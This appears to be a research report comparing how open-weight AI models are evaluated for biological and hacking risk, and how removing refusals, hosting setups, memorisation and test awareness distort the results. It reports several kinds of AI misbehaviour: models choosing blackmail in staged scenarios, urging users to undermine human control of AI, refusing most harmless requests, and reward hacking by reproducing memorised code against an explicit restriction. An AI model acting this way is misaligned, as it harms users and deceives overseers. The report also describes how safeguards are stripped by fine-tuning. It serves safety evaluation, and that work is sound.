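The model's biology scores rose substantially after retraining, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. On one set of written questions about the stages of a biological attack, the original model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model beat the human experts. The retrained model was still worse than o3 on three of the four main tests and worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures.

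After extra training, gpt-oss had a small lead over the Chinese models. It matched Kimi K2 on practical know-how and did slightly better than R1-0528 on laboratory procedures. It was clearly ahead only on a new troubleshooting test, where it had been ahead even before the extra training.

The hacking scores barely changed. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles.

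OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold. For biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release. It also underestimated what the Chinese models could do, because it gave them neither the extra training nor the same tools. That error made gpt-oss look like a bigger addition to the existing risk than it was, so correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's case for release. It would also show that the models already available were more dangerous than their scores suggested.

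No public study appears to have done the same for a Chinese model since. The closest evidence covers only the removal of safeguards. In *Open weights, no brakes*, an account of Anthropic's tests, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. That is less than an eight-hundredth of the budget OpenAI assumed, but it does not show how much new ability an attacker could add by spending more.

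Further training alone let GLM-5.3 build more than three times as many working exploits as GLM-5.2 in Z.ai's six-hour test, which suggests that such training could improve a model's hacking ability a lot. OpenAI's attempt gained almost nothing from training on 264 puzzles, but Z.ai trained its model on a much larger scale. Few criminals could train a model on that scale, but a well-funded state might be able to.

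### How much do hosting and settings matter?

An evaluator can use the developer's own service, rent the model from another host or run the weights on its own servers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which seems to be the form Z.ai serves to its customers. CAISI checked that compression and setup had not damaged the model by reproducing Z.ai's scores on a science test and a mathematics test. These matching scores are good evidence that the model was intact for short questions, but weaker evidence for agent tasks of several hundred steps, where small errors could build up.

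The way an evaluator sets up a test can change a model's score. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which mostly specifies how to format the answer. GLM-5.3's hacking score rose almost fourteenfold after Japan's AI Safety Institute corrected three settings.

The test setup can change a model's behaviour as much as its ability. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in two setups for Anzen Research, a small independent auditor. One used Moonshot's own service, with written reasoning on and the company's filter active. The other used the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter.

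| What the audit measured | Moonshot AI's service | Weights on another host |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty under pressure (higher is better) | 94% | 51% |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control of AI | 7% | 95% |
| Attempts to persuade users to commit acts almost everyone condemns | 0% | 58% |
| Harmless requests refused or blocked | 70% | 4% |

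Kimi K3 looks honest and overcautious in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column it argues for almost anything. Agarwal treats the results from Moonshot AI's service as a lower bound on misbehaviour and recommends that auditors publish the full range of results.

We can't tell from the audit which change mattered, because the host, the filter and the reasoning all changed together. A blocked answer contains no threat and no propaganda, so the filter may account for much of the difference. Reasoning may also account for some. In other studies, reasoning made Qwen models' motives look worse but made Gemini 3 Pro less willing to argue for terrible acts, so its effect on Kimi K3 is hard to predict. Testing the same weights on the same host with and without reasoning would show that effect.

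The filter also distorted a test of knowledge. Moonshot AI's service returned nothing for 93.1% of the harmless WMDP-Biology questions that Agarwal sent it. Counting those blanks as wrong would have given Kimi K3 at most 7% on those questions, whereas Agarwal reports a score of 88.9% for the benchmark. American services cause the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4% overall because its provider blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, but it got 65.1% of the others right.

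The audit deserves some caution because it used single exchanges without tools, which provide little evidence about long agent tasks. Its results section and appendix also seem to give different figures for how many unsafe requests Kimi K3 refused. Moonshot AI had not replied when the audit came out. But Agarwal published the logs, so others can check the figures. The largest gaps in the table are also far too large to be due to chance.

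### Right answers from memory

A model can also score well because it has seen the material before. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. According to Pogorelec, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes confirmed a flaw it had already spotted.

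A model that remembers the original program can look for a planted flaw by checking what has changed. Remembering the program would help less with most real flaws, because the original contains them too. The test therefore probably overstates GLM-5.3's ability to find unknown flaws. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve this, because the remembered code is in the model's weights.

GLM-5.3 broke no rule in those runs. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told the model not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word and used it to reach the correct answer. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which here means producing the expected answer by ignoring a restriction central to the test. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have recorded these runs as successes.

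Pogorelec reports that Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the problem may inflate all models' scores without changing their ranking. There is also some evidence that GLM-5.3's skill goes beyond memory. Vonk describes a session in which an Anthropic researcher had the model work on a popular browser for a day and supervised it for less than an hour. The model found several previously unknown flaws, which it can't have memorised, and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. But this was a single session at a competing company, with some human help, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

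Evaluators usually guard against leaked questions by keeping tests private. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.6 by four percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but by 18 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Training on public tasks or similar ones could explain the difference between these gaps, but so could a real weakness in the skill PortBench measures.

### When the model recognises the test

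Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's responses to a staged scenario, and in every one the model explicitly wrote that it was being tested. Two other models that Agarwal used as judges found such statements in 93 and 73 of the responses, partly because they were given only the beginning of long ones. Kimi K3 used the phrase "agentic misalignment", the name of Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in 42 responses and named Anthropic in 53. Its training data probably included material about the experiment.

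One worry is that a model that recognises a test will behave well only during the test. Agarwal's results partly support this. On the unfiltered weights, Kimi K3 recognised the test in 91% of 100 runs of a blackmail scenario and chose blackmail in at least 22%. It must therefore have done both in at least 13 runs, so recognising a test doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour. In a scenario about leaking secrets, it recognised the test in only 36% of runs but never leaked anything, so stated recognition alone can't explain its good behaviour there.

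Among other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the test in 1% of runs and chose blackmail in 98%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 61% and never chose blackmail. Neo Research had earlier raised concerns about V4 Pro detecting tests, so how often a model detects them probably depends on the test. A model may also notice a test without saying so, particularly if it doesn't write out its reasoning.

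A new scenario would at least stop models from identifying the test as Anthropic's experiment. Evaluators could also compare runs in which a model mentions the test with runs in which it doesn't. A low rate of blackmail in a well-known scenario is still weak evidence that a model is safe, but a high rate is harder to dismiss, because a model that adjusts its behaviour to pass tests would be unlikely to resort to blackmail in one.

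### Who is doing the testing?

Almost every evaluator has something to gain from the results. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also restricts exports to Z.ai under its older name, Zhipu. The former State Department official who calls for more testing of Chinese models in Just Security also wants to use the results to justify restrictions on them. The official writes that the United States should "go on offense against China's AI developers" and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting the article's proposed safety standards, which do not exist yet.

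The same article calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak" and cites a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams. It leaves out CAISI's more mixed report on GLM-5.2, which was already public, so the selectivity in this case came from someone using the evidence rather than from CAISI.

Rivalry can push the results in either direction. American companies look better if Chinese models seem weak, but the case for restricting those models is stronger if they seem dangerous. Anthropic, for example, would like customers to think its models are better than Z.ai's, yet a very capable GLM-5.3 would strengthen its argument against releasing such models. Security firms benefit from alarm because they sell testing and protection.

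Independent auditors have fewer conflicts of interest but depend on the companies they study. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for "prohibitive biological use" after Agarwal sent biology test questions through its service. Agarwal found no sign that the revocation had altered any results, but an auditor could lose access halfway through a study.

Agreement between evaluators is more convincing when their interests or their methods differ. These are the findings with the best support of that kind:

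| Finding | Who found it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 is good at single hacking tasks but stalls in long attacks | UK AISI, Irregular | Both tested it without human guidance |
| GLM-5.3 earns about 8 to 10 of the 16 points on ExploitBench | Z.ai, Japan's AI Safety Institute, CAISI | All three used the same public flaws |
| GLM-5.3 is about four months behind leading American models at hacking | CAISI, Anthropic | Epoch AI's index puts the gap at six to seven months |
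| GLM-5.3 often helps with attacks | Irregular, Anthropic | Neither tested it behind Z.ai's full set of filters |

CAISI's four-month estimate comes from AsiaOne, and Anthropic's estimate follows from its comparison with Mythos Preview. The agreement between the three ExploitBench scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because any solutions GLM-5.3 saw in training would have raised all of them.

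The agreement on GLM-5.2 is stronger because UK AISI and Irregular reached the same finding with different tasks and hosting. No comparable agreement exists for manipulation or blackmail, where evaluators have seldom tested the same Chinese model in the same way.

### What are attackers doing with open models?

A test score measures what a model can do in a laboratory. The clearest public evidence about real attacks comes from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

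The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for authorised security tests that lets an AI agent run hacking tools by itself. The NCSC says attacks have become cheaper largely because these frameworks are widely available, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most common framework is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

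*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for further work. But none of the weaknesses were new. The NCSC says an agent can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected API in minutes, for example, but that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

An attacker looking for forgotten keys doesn't need the skill to write a new exploit for Chrome's V8 engine. It matters more that an agent is cheap to run and can search exhaustively without breaks. A model several months behind the best closed ones may be good enough for this, so the capability lag is a poor measure of this kind of harm. Cost per run is probably a better measure, but few evaluators report it.

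The NCSC says the attacks are noisy and easy to detect, which matches the Fudan tests, where models kept setting off traps. This is another reason to treat results from undefended networks as overestimates. Like Tencent's Atuin, the frameworks add software that makes a model more useful, so tests with a simple agent may underestimate what criminals already have.

The rise began at about the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but that is weak evidence that the release caused it. Martin names no model in his account of the NCSC's findings, and "open models" could include American or European ones. Resellers may be supplying closed models as well. The frameworks could also have spread in the same months.

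The size of the rise is also uncertain. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise. Both can be true if attacks have increased, but by less than the number of flaws defenders are finding. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

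In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' aims. Without public records of which models the attackers used, nobody can say how much Chinese open-weight models contribute.
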